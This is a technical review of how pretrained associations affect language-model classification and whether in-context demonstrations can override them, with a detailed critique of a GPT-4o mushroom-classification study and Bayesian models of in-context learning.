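# Wrong pretrained associations in language-model classification, and whether labelled examples can overwrite them

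## What a pretrained prior is and how labelled examples can contradict it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. During pretraining, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. A user can then turn the model into a classifier without further training. The user writes a prompt that contains, for example, a film review and ends with "Label:", then compares the probability of "POS" as the next word with that of "NEG".

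"POS" and "NEG" are the label words here: the words among which the model must choose its answer. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, write the choice as

answer = arg max P(y | x, C), taken over all label words y,

where x is the input and C is the rest of the prompt. The model itself stays fixed, so the user can influence the answer only through the wording of the prompt.

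Classification is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Each example, an input with its label, is called a demonstration. In-context learning is the change in predictions that demonstrations cause. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) stress in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that, unlike ordinary machine learning, it updates no weights. In a simple case from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the prompt lists a dozen sentences, with "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each pleasant remark, and the model labels a new complaint "bar". Pretraining cannot have taught the model that "bar" stands for a bad meal, so the mapping must come from the prompt.

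Most label words have a meaning, though, so the demonstrations can agree or disagree with the answer the model would have given without them. The table shows three versions of one prompt, adapted from *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025).

| Part of the prompt | No examples | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Label each review POS or NEG. | Label each review POS or NEG. | Label each review POS or NEG. |
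| Demonstration | (none) | Amazing film! → POS | Amazing film! → NEG |
| Demonstration | (none) | Waste of time. → NEG | Waste of time. → POS |
| Query | I laughed all the way through. → | I laughed all the way through. → | I laughed all the way through. → |

With no examples, a competent model answers POS, and correctly labelled examples support that answer. If the labels are reversed, the examples support NEG, and the model's answer depends on whether they or its pretrained associations have more influence.

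Those earlier associations make up the prior, which is what the model would predict from pretraining alone, before it sees any labelled examples of the task. Researchers usually infer the prior from the model's zero-shot answers. This is slightly imprecise, because most models in use were also trained later on instructions and human ratings, which adds other associations.

A prior can be detected only where it leads to a wrong answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that take pictures as well as text. These models often answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. That answer would be right for an ordinary peacock, but we couldn't tell from it whether the model had counted the legs or recalled what birds look like. The study therefore compared pictures that agree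 with the prior and pictures that conflict with it. Sixteen demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on the conflicting pictures and by only 2.9 on the others.

### Label words, their meanings, and cues

Studies use "prior" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

A model may favour some label words whatever the input is, which Fei and colleagues call vanilla-label bias. One likely cause is that some label words are more common than others in the pretraining text. Researchers can detect the bias by giving the model an input with no content and checking which label word gets the highest probability. Calibration is meant to remove the bias by rescaling the output probabilities.

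Pretraining also shapes how a model interprets a label word, and the user may mean something else by it. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) examines the word "toxic". Some datasets use their label only for attacks on people's identity, while a dataset of gaming chat uses its label for any disruptive behaviour. A model can understand a message correctly and still mislabel it because its definition of "toxic" is wider or narrower than the dataset's.

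Finally, the model may link a cue (a feature of the input) to a label. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o classified mushrooms in *Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025), it took an almond smell as a sign of poison, while the dataset's labels associated it with edible mushrooms. Neither a misunderstanding of the word "poisonous" nor a general leaning towards that answer would explain this.

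Pretrained associations between cues and labels are often useful. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) mixed the variables of unrelated datasets, such as housing prices and wine quality, and had GPT-3 judge from names and descriptions alone which variables would help predict the outcome. In three of four mixtures, its judgements completely separated the two datasets' variables.

These priors can be hard to tell apart. Fei and colleagues gave the model GPT-J random English words and found no preference between "hate" and "neutral". When the random words came from a hate-speech dataset, the model gave 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". This probably reflects many weak cues adding up, because the preference appeared only with words from that dataset. It still resembles a preference for a label word, since the random words have no meaning as a whole.

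With reversed labels, an example such as "Amazing film! → NEG" could mean that NEG is now the word for praise, or that praise now counts against a film. Both readings give the same predictions, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. In the mushroom task, "poisonous" keeps its meaning, and the model only has to link one cue, the almond smell, to the opposite label. A model might succeed at one task and fail at the other, so experiments with reversed labels provide only limited evidence about the almond smell.

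In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues removed the labels' meaning altogether. They replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so the model could infer which label went with which reviews only from the demonstrations.

### How text creates an association

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys work on such associations. It separates "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model learns in training, from "acquired" ones, which it learns from the demonstrations. The studies it reviews trace many instinctive shortcuts to words that are frequent, or often occur together, in the pretraining text.

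Frequency only partly explains a pretrained association, and ordinary pretraining text is too varied to isolate the other factors. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, therefore trained small models (68 million weights each) from scratch on simple children's stories, with added stories about two invented categories, valins, which are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. The study varied how the added stories expressed the link between category and feature. Some repeated the bare rule, while others described individual members, exceptions, or circumstances that made the feature more or less apt. One model was trained on a mixture of all of these.

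The test compared the probability each model gave to "fast" after different openings. If a model has learned the association well, this probability should be highest after "The pezzdens with new engines are" and somewhat lower after "The pezzdens are". Adding "blue", as in "The blue pezzdens are", should make little difference. The probability should be lower after "The pezzdens with old engines are" and lowest after "The slow pezzdens are". Mun and colleagues counted how often neighbouring pairs in this ranking came out in the right order.

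With repetition alone, the association survived an irrelevant detail such as "blue" in 90% of comparisons, but a strengthening context raised it above the plain sentence in only 3%. The pattern reversed with stories about circumstances, where strengthening succeeded in 62% of comparisons and the default survived in 35%. The mixture did best overall at 51%, modestly above the 47% for repetition alone.

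The figure of 0.03 is hard to interpret because the score compares the target word with the likeliest next word and so cannot rise above zero. A model that already ranks "fast" first after the plain sentence cannot score higher. Weakening contexts do not have this problem. Every model lowered its expectation of the target word in them at least 0.86 of the time, but none reliably ranked a weakened association above an outright contradicted one (0.13 at best). The models may have been reacting to the longer, less familiar phrases as much as to the effect of an old engine on speed.

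Larger models trained on ordinary text show a related pattern. Mun and colleagues tested 199 real pairs, such as lemons and yellow. In the smallest model, contexts meant to strengthen the association did so in 81.9% of comparisons. In the largest, with 32 billion weights, they did so in 49.7%, which is about chance. If text repeatedly links almond smells to poison and seldom mentions the mushrooms for which this fails, a model would probably learn a strong default with no exception for mushrooms.

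### Weakening, overriding and overwriting

Demonstrations that contradict a prior can weaken it or override it. Suppose that without examples, the model gives NEG a probability of 0.03 for the query "I laughed all the way through" from the table. If reversed demonstrations raise this to 0.30, they have weakened the prior, but the answer is still POS. If they raise it to 0.65, the answer changes to NEG. Demonstrations have overridden the prior when the model follows them in most cases where the two conflict.

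Overwriting is a stricter standard, under which the prior leaves no trace and predictions are as accurate and confident as they would be if it had agreed with the labels. If correct labels bring the model to 0.97 for POS, reversed labels would have to bring it to about 0.97 for NEG across the whole test set. Kossen and colleagues found models that met the weaker standard but not this one. With reversed labels, the models did better than guessing but stayed less certain than with the usual labels, and the gap levelled off as examples accumulated.

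Demonstrations in the prompt do not change the model's weights. Once the user removes them, the model returns the same zero-shot probabilities as before, with the same wrong associations, even if the demonstrations had completely overwritten the prior. A lasting change requires fine-tuning, which updates the weights through further training on labelled data. The prior may also still influence answers while the demonstrations are present. When Gao and Gao used meaningful label words, they found that the components that look up labels in the demonstrations did not account for the part of the answer that follows word meaning.

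### Measures

When labels are reversed, accuracy depends on which labels count as correct. Wei and colleagues score against the original labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations scores below 50% on a two-label task. Kossen and colleagues score against the reversed labels, so such a model scores above 50%. If every answer is one of the two label words, the two scores add up to 100%.

Judging whether labelled examples have overwritten a prior requires measuring the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the test set. It is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and falls without limit as that probability shrinks. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, whether or not it is right. Suppose there are two labels, and one model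 gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 while another gives it 0.60. Both answers count as accurate, but the log likelihoods are −0.05 and −0.51, and the entropies are 0.20 and 0.67, out of a maximum of 0.69. Gao and Gao use the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

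For tasks where the prior is only sometimes wrong, Casanova and colleagues define a rescue rate, the share of zero-shot errors that a fuller prompt corrects. It was 34.8% across their toxicity datasets. The net effect also depends on the corruption rate, the share of correct zero-shot answers that the fuller prompt spoils. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, a rescue rate of 35% corrects 7 of its 20 errors, but a corruption rate of 9% cancels the gain by spoiling about 7 of its 80 correct answers.

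Krishna Kumar reports a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and concludes that none of them can adopt reversed labels. This measure is best ignored, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed label. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero by definition.

The accuracy figures in the same paper are more useful. On a standard set of film-review sentences, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, reached 90.4% zero-shot. After eight demonstrations with reversed labels, it scored 47.4% against the original labels, which means that 52.6% of its answers matched the reversed ones. A model that had fully adopted the reversed rule would score about 10% against the original labels, because it would get wrong nearly everything it used to get right. At 47.4%, the answers are close to chance under either rule, so the 43-point fall shows that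 the demonstrations cancelled the prior but did not override it. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that GPT-3 models could "remove" their priors but could not override them.

Even then, different predictions on individual reviews can produce the same average. The model may assign each label a probability near 50% on every review, which puts its entropy close to the maximum. Or it may confidently follow the old rule on half the reviews and the new rule on the rest, which gives low entropy and a very poor log likelihood.

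## A worked case: GPT-4o and the smell of poisonous mushrooms

The mushroom example comes from Jia and colleagues, a robotics group at the University of Tokyo that wanted to know whether a chat model could replace an ordinary machine-learning program. Their system, Mockingbird, has the model act as a function in a program. The programmer declares the function's inputs and outputs but writes no code for the steps between. In the mushroom task, the input is a list of physical features (cap colour, smell, bruising and so on) and the output is "Edible" or "Poisonous". GPT-4o must write its reasoning in a "remarks" field before it answers.

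### Stored cases and written reflections

During training, GPT-4o classifies mushrooms one at a time, and Mockingbird compares each answer with the dataset's label. If they match, the exchange stays in the prompt unchanged. If they differ, Mockingbird gives GPT-4o the wrong answer, the reasoning behind it and the correct label, and prompts it to analyse the mistake and write notes on how to avoid similar ones. Mockingbird then replaces the wrong answer in the stored exchange with the correct label, and the reasoning with the notes.

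The resulting demonstrations contain much more than a short example like "Amazing film! → POS". One note from a parallel task, on the survival of sick horses, is over 200 words long and lists signs of recovery that GPT-4o had missed.

Jia and colleagues repeated the procedure with room for 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 stored cases. They mention a test on 1,000 records, but their percentages fit a test on only those of the 1,000 that were left after training. For example, the percentages match 372 correct answers out of 1,000 with no stored cases and 937 out of 940 with 60. In a second set of runs, they had GPT-4o write a short program to do the classifying instead, because a program runs thousands of times faster than a query to the model.

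| Stored cases | GPT-4o classifies each mushroom | A program by GPT-4o classifies them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% | 89.7% |
| 20 | 56.9% | 10.2% |
| 40 | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| 60 | 99.7% | 89.6% |
| 80 | 83.6% | 89.9% |

When GPT-4o did the classifying itself, it started well below the 50% of a coin toss, came close to a perfect score with 60 cases, and then lost 16 points with 80. (The paper's discussion puts the peak at around 40 cases. This looks like a slip, because the fall of 16.14% that it reports from the peak to 80 cases is correct only for the score at 60.)

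Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o began with "harmful" knowledge from pretraining, and that the stored cases gradually reduced the influence of that knowledge. As evidence, they quote GPT-4o's remarks from two runs. With no stored cases, it wrote that one mushroom's almond odour was "often associated with poisonous species" and that the mushroom was not safe to eat. After training, it wrote that another mushroom's almond-like odour, yellow cap and spore print were "commonly associated with edible mushrooms".

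### Almond smells in the data and in real mushrooms

The records come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), one of the standard practice datasets in machine learning. Its 8,124 entries are hypothetical samples of 23 species, based on descriptions in a 1981 field guide. Species whose edibility the guide lists as unknown are labelled poisonous, so "poisonous" here means "not known to be safe".

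The counts by smell in *Mushroom data set*, an online walk-through of the file, can be combined with the labels as follows.

| Smell | Records | Edible | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,528 | 3,408 | 120 |
| Foul | 2,160 | 0 | 2,160 |
| Fishy | 576 | 0 | 576 |
| Spicy | 576 | 0 | 576 |
| Almond | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Anise | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Creosote, musty or pungent | 484 | 0 | 484 |

All 400 almond-smelling records are edible, so GPT-4o's first remark was wrong for this dataset. Smell is also by far the most useful feature. Ferguson (2022), in *Unit 6*, ran an algorithm that searches for the best single-feature rule. The resulting rule used smell and classified 98.52% of the records correctly. All 120 mistakes were poisonous mushrooms with no smell that were classified as edible.

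The rule works so well because the file covers only 23 species. The field guide warns that there is no simple rule for judging whether a mushroom is edible.

Mycological sources broadly support the link between an almond smell and edible mushrooms, with some reservations. The best-known example is *Agaricus augustus*, or the Prince, a large relative of the common shop mushroom. First Nature's *Agaricus augustus Fr* describes it as a prized edible species with an almond scent. MykoWeb's *Agaricus subrufescens* lists several close relatives that smell of almonds or anise. MykoWeb's *Agaricus sylvicola* describes one almond-scented species as "edible and excellent", although some people may be sensitive to it.

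Smell is only part of the identification, however. According to the Beaty Museum's *Agaricus augustus*, people often fall ill after confusing poisonous *Agaricus* species with edible ones, but the poisonous species lack the Prince's combination of almond odour, shaggy stem and flat brownish scales.

The most likely reason for a language model to connect almonds with poison is cyanide. Bitter almonds release hydrogen cyanide when crushed, and their smell is a familiar sign of cyanide poisoning in both medicine and detective stories. Pretraining text probably contains many passages about this and far fewer about the scent of the Prince. This is conjecture, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training text and Jia and colleagues did not try to trace the association. General caution may also have contributed, since most writing about wild mushrooms includes a warning not to eat any that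 you can't identify with certainty.

### What a score of 37.2% can mean

Jia and colleagues point out that a person who knew their accuracy was far below 50% could do fairly well by reversing every answer. Reversing GPT-4o's answers would have produced 62.8% accuracy, which is better than guessing but far below the 98.5% achievable from smell alone. If GPT-4o had known exactly which features matter and only attached the wrong labels to them, the reversed score would have been much higher. Its prior must have been a mixture of correct and incorrect associations, so a rule such as "do the opposite" would not have been enough. The stored cases had to correct some associations and leave others unchanged.

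The almond remark does not explain the score either, at least if the test records resembled the full file. Only 4.9% of the mushrooms in the file smell of almonds, so calling all of them poisonous would lower the score by 4.9 points. A model that called every mushroom poisonous would still score 48.2%, the share of poisonous records. To score 37.2%, GPT-4o would have had to call more than a fifth of the poisonous mushrooms edible, even if it also got every edible one wrong.

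This is hard to believe, and a likelier explanation is that the test records did not resemble the full file. Jia and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 1,000 records. They may have taken the first 1,000, which is an easy way to shorten a long file, but this file is not in random order. Of the first ten records, which Ferguson prints, four smell of almonds, two of anise, three are pungent and one has no smell. Only the three pungent ones are poisonous. Almond-smelling mushrooms from grass and meadows alone make up about 250 of the first 1,000 records, although the whole file has only 400 almond-smelling records.

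If the test used these records, a wrong association with almonds could have caused many errors. Anise is as common as almond in the full file, and GPT-4o might well have treated the two sweet smells alike. Mushrooms with either smell could make up half of the test or more, enough to account for most of the 628 errors.

But on such a test, a low score would no longer prove that GPT-4o had a wrong association with any cue. Suppose that 90% of the test mushrooms were edible. A model that answered "Poisonous" whenever it was uncertain would then score far below 50%, even if it had no wrong belief about almonds. The remark about almonds is evidence that GPT-4o applied such a belief to at least one mushroom. A count of its errors by smell would show how widely this belief affected its answers, but Jia and colleagues do not report one.

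### The programs that GPT-4o wrote

The first program, which GPT-4o wrote without any training cases, classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul or fishy and as edible otherwise. A comment in the code justifies this rule as common domain knowledge. On the full file, the rule would correctly classify 2,736 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and all the edible ones, for an accuracy of 85.5%.

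In the actual test it scored 89.7%. A random draw of 1,000 records would rarely move the score by more than two or three points, so even this small difference is a further sign that the selection of records was unusual.

The other five programs' scores are stranger, because each is within half a point of either 90% or 10%. If about 10% of the test records were poisonous, a program that always answered "Edible" would score about 90%, and one that always answered "Poisonous" would score about 10%. The foul-or-fishy rule would answer "Edible" for nearly every record from the top of the file, because the poisonous mushrooms there tend to be pungent. The 89.7% score may therefore reflect little knowledge of smells.

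The paper does not print the programs GPT-4o had written after 20 and 40 cases, so it is uncertain what went wrong with them. They may have classified nearly every mushroom as poisonous, or applied a sensible rule with the labels reversed, perhaps because of a coding error. In these runs, GPT-4o rewrites its program only after a mistake in training, so the final version depends heavily on the last mistake. A single poisonous mushroom misclassified as edible might be enough to make the new rule far too cautious.

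These results make it hard to describe GPT-4o's prior as one fixed set of associations. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o treated an almond smell as a warning when it judged a single mushroom. When it wrote a general rule, it named two bad smells and treated every other mushroom as safe, including those that smell of almonds. The rule never mentions almonds, so it need not reflect any association with them. But the weights were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the task in the prompt or from chance in the output.

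The effect of examples also depended on whether GPT-4o answered directly or wrote a program. Twenty training cases raised GPT-4o's own accuracy by about 20 points but lowered the accuracy of its program by almost 80. A researcher who measured only the programs would conclude that GPT-4o began with good knowledge and that examples ruined it. The prior is therefore best understood as what a model predicts under a particular prompt, and a zero-shot score estimates it for that prompt only.

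### How much the labels contributed

The score of 99.7% with 60 cases is the study's best evidence that labelled examples can override a wrong prior. Even if the test was so lopsided that a program that always answered "Edible" would have scored about 90%, GPT-4o must have learned to recognise poisonous mushrooms as well as to label fewer edible ones poisonous. But none of its other scores would beat that program, including the 83.6% with 80 cases.

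It is less clear what produced the improvement, because each corrected case contains both a label and a written reflection, and the study has no run with labels alone. The reflections could have helped a good deal. If GPT-4o once wrote that almond smells are a good sign, it could apply this to later mushrooms without inferring anything from the labels. The next section covers how many cases of a rare smell 60 examples are likely to include. This study also can't settle whether showing models their own errors helps in general, so the report later turns to evidence from text classification.

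The horse task suggests that reflections do not reliably help. Accuracy moved between 51% and 58% with no steady trend. Jia and colleagues blame reflections that were too vague to act on, such as advice to take a comprehensive overview. They suspect that GPT-4o had too little knowledge about sick horses to explain its errors. It may already have had the right knowledge about mushrooms and needed only to be prompted to use it.

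That knowledge may even have included the answers. Since 1997, the dataset's documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987), has contained a set of rules by the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch. The first rule is that a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almonds, anise or nothing, and four rules together classify the entire file correctly. There are many copies of the dataset and many tutorials online, so GPT-4o had probably seen this rule in pretraining. If so, it learned both the wrong association and its correction there. With no stored cases, it drew on the general link between almonds and poison, but dozens of records in the dataset's distinctive format might have led it to recall what people have written about this dataset.

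In that case the experiment would show that examples can help a model choose between two associations it already has, which is easier than learning a new one that contradicts its prior. The study did not rename the features or reverse the label for almond-smelling mushrooms only, either of which would help to separate the two possibilities.

Another weakness is that the mushroom results come from one model, by now an old one, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Two of its tables happen to allow a rough check on how much results vary, because both give GPT-4o's accuracy with 40 stored cases at predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. One gives 77.4% and the other 81.1%. Examples make little difference on that task, so if the same settings can still produce results almost four points apart, the variation could be much larger for mushrooms. The drop in accuracy from 60 to 80 cases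 might then reflect an unlucky choice of cases more than any harm from a longer prompt. The procedure also doesn't help every model, since seven of the 20 that Jia and colleagues tried on the *Titanic* task did worse with 40 stored cases than with none.

The comparison with human competitors deserves little weight. According to the paper, the 60-case run beat the top score of 98.51% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. But Duch's rules classify every record in the UCI file correctly, and so does a standard rule-learning algorithm that Ferguson tried. A competition on the same data should have had many perfect scores, so the leaderboard probably used different data or a different measure.

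Finally, the evidence about almonds rests on two quoted remarks about two different mushrooms. The second is captioned as coming from the run with 80 cases, but the name of its log file suggests a run with 60. The first remark also cites a white spore print. Most almond-smelling mushrooms in the dataset have black or brown spores, and the Prince's print is chocolate-brown according to MykoWeb's *Agaricus augustus*, so GPT-4o may have misread the record. The reasons GPT-4o wrote may also not be what determined its answers. A more direct test would change only the smell in one record from "none" to "almond" and measure how much the probability of "Poisonous" rises, first without stored cases and then with them.

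## What probability theory predicts when examples contradict a prior

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If language models applied it to the labelled examples in a prompt, we could calculate how many contradicting examples it takes to override a given prior. Several researchers have argued that in-context learning roughly follows this rule. Even where models depart from it, the rule helps separate failures that any careful learner would share from those that need another explanation.

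### Inferring the task from the examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this account. It starts from the fact that the sentences in a document are related. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model must infer the kind of document from its first sentences. Xie and colleagues call this the document's concept. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" fit the biography concept, so GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

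In classification, the concept is the task, meaning the rule that maps inputs to labels. The model's prediction is then an average over all the tasks it might be facing:

P(label | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(label | query, task) × P(task | prompt).

The prior assigns a probability to each task. Each demonstration then raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers the probability of the others.

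Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions of such a model approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. Their proof assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of simple random processes (hidden Markov models) and that the model has learned this mixture perfectly. The task in the prompt must be part of the mixture. Prompts also string together unrelated examples, which ordinary documents rarely do, so each example must provide enough evidence for the task to outweigh the confusion this format causes. Real text meets these conditions only loosely. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

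### How many examples it takes

Suppose only two tasks are possible, the usual mapping of reviews to labels and the reversed one. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the examples' log likelihood ratios.

The odds are the probability of the reversed mapping divided by the probability of the usual one. The posterior odds are these odds after accounting for the examples. An example's likelihood ratio is the probability of its label under the reversed mapping divided by that label's probability under the usual mapping.

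Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the reversed mapping, and 10% of labels are wrong under either mapping. The example "Amazing film! → NEG" then has a probability of 0.9 under the reversed mapping and 0.1 under the usual one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed mapping by 9.

| Reversed examples | Odds (reversed : usual) | Probability of reversed mapping | Probability of NEG for a new positive review |
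|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 59,049 : 99 | 99.8% | 0.90 |

Two examples weaken the prior and three override it. Five practically overwrite it, because the model then gives NEG a probability of about 0.90, the same as it would give POS after five correctly labelled examples.

A stronger prior makes little difference, because it counts only once while every example adds evidence against it. Seven reversed examples would overcome prior odds of a million to one. The assumed share of wrong labels matters more. If it were 40%, each example would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and overcoming prior odds of 99 to 1 would take twelve examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) corrects output probabilities using a related idea, that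 a more surprising label should shift the model's prior further.

The exception is a prior probability of exactly zero, which stays at zero however often it is multiplied by 9. Bayes' rule therefore can't lead to a mapping that the prior rules out. According to *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), the probability instead concentrates on whichever available task best explains the examples.

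Xie and colleagues observed such a failure in small models trained on an artificial language with five concepts. The models learned from examples of those concepts but not from examples of five new ones. A large model's prior for reversed sentiment labels is probably not zero, since pretraining text contains plenty of sarcasm and arbitrary codes. It is harder to say whether the prior is above zero for stranger mappings.

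### Beliefs about a rare cue

In the film-review example, every demonstration is evidence about the mapping, but when the model is wrong about a single cue, only examples with that cue can change the odds. Consider two rules for classifying mushrooms that differ only in whether an almond smell means "edible" or "poisonous". A mushroom with no smell is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio adds nothing to the sum.

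About 5% of the mushrooms in the dataset from the previous section have this smell. The chance that 20 randomly chosen examples include none of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. For 60 examples it is about 5%.

One such mushroom may not be enough, because overriding the belief takes three with the same prior odds and label noise as before. Three or more appear in 8% of random sets of 20 examples and 58% of random sets of 60. GPT-4o's stored cases may have included many more if they came from the top of the file, where the smell is common.

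Examples can correct a belief about a cue only if they contain that cue or the prior links it to something else they contain. For instance, if one of the possible rules is that all sweet-smelling mushrooms are edible, mushrooms that smell of anise are also evidence about mushrooms that smell of almonds. But a user who suspects a particular wrong association would do better to pick examples that contain the cue than to add more random ones.

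### Why the first few examples may not help

With only two possible tasks, every reversed example favours the reversed mapping. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows that with many possible tasks, as in a real model, contradicting examples can at first favour the familiar task. In the paper's mathematical model, pretraining tasks form clusters of similar tasks. A few examples mainly change how probable each cluster is, which leads the model to retrieve the closest familiar task. Many examples also shift the clusters towards the new task, and the model learns it.

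Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with examples of "biased addition", whose answers differ from those of ordinary addition. They scored the same outputs against both the ordinary and the biased rule.

| Examples | Errors if ordinary addition is correct | Errors if biased addition is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
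| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

With two examples of the altered rule, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum about 66% of the time, up from 25% with none. The examples apparently showed that the task was some kind of addition before they showed which kind. Reversed sentiment labels could have the same effect, since "Amazing film! → NEG" also shows that the task concerns opinions of films. Lin and Lee explain the mild effect of random labels similarly: a few examples can identify a familiar task even if their labels are wrong, but with many examples the model begins to fit the wrong labels.

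GPT-4 still gave the ordinary sum about 15% of the time after 16 examples. Under Bayes' rule, one example would have ruled out ordinary addition if the model had treated every example as certain to be correct. It must therefore have allowed for errors in the examples or given them less weight than the rule requires.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe such a discount with a formula:

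log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log prior odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, this is the ordinary sum, in which each example counts equally. If α is between zero and one, each further example counts for less than the one before. The probability of the new behaviour rises slowly at first, then quickly around the point where the odds are even, and finally levels off.

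The study fitted this curve to probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was prompted with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona such as a narcissist. It also shifted the model's internal activations by varying amounts, which changes b in the formula. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the three label words in a financial-news sentiment task.

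With the discount, strong priors take many more examples to override. As an illustration, if α were 0.5 in the film-review example, odds of 99 to 1 would take five examples instead of three, and odds of a million to one would take 40 instead of seven. The close fit is weaker evidence that models calculate with Bayes' rule, because the study estimated the prior from the same curves it set out to explain.

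### Results that would contradict the theory

Under Bayes' rule, a prior can delay learning but cannot limit it permanently. The evidence grows with each example while the log prior odds stay fixed, so predictions with reversed labels must eventually become as accurate and confident as predictions with the usual ones. This holds even with the discount that Bigelow and colleagues found, because the discounted evidence still grows without limit. The lasting gap that Kossen and colleagues measured therefore conflicts with the theory, unless it would have closed with more examples than fit in the prompt.

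The order of the examples should not matter either, because a sum is the same in any order. This assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, their model's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points, even though they had trained it on the kind of text that their theory assumes. Kossen and colleagues also found that examples placed near the query influence the prediction more.

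Order effects are weaker evidence against the theory than a permanent gap. Because ordinary text changes topic, a Bayesian model could allow for a change of task partway through the prompt, which would justify giving recent examples more weight.

### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a further requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives the next flip a 30% chance of heads. The model then generates flips 51 to 99 and predicts flip 100. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the prediction for flip 100, averaged over many runs, must still be 30%. If the average drifts from 30%, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

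Falck and colleagues ran such tests on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 with three kinds of artificial data: coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian program.

On coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 flips after seeing 50, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with the patient texts. As the models saw more data, their uncertainty about the coin shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and at close to the right rate in Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3.

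Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests are convincing evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but they reveal little about what happens when examples contradict a prior. The tests use long chains of model-generated data, in which small errors can accumulate. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63%. Few-shot classification avoids this accumulation because the user supplies the examples and the model predicts only one label. The tests also used data for which the models had no strong, incorrect prior.

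Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much these effects worsen predictions. They measured prediction loss in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit. After 256 random zeros and ones, the losses of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol higher than that of a Bayesian program. With few examples, the models' predictions were also clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies of the symbols so far.

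These sequences had no meaning that could conflict with pretraining. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant, because the models it tested often began with a bias towards one side of the coin. With enough flips in the prompt, they broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the remaining errors came from the models' starting bias rather than from how they updated. The flips also had more influence than explicit instructions about the coin's bias. But a belief about a coin is probably easier to change than the meaning of "positive".

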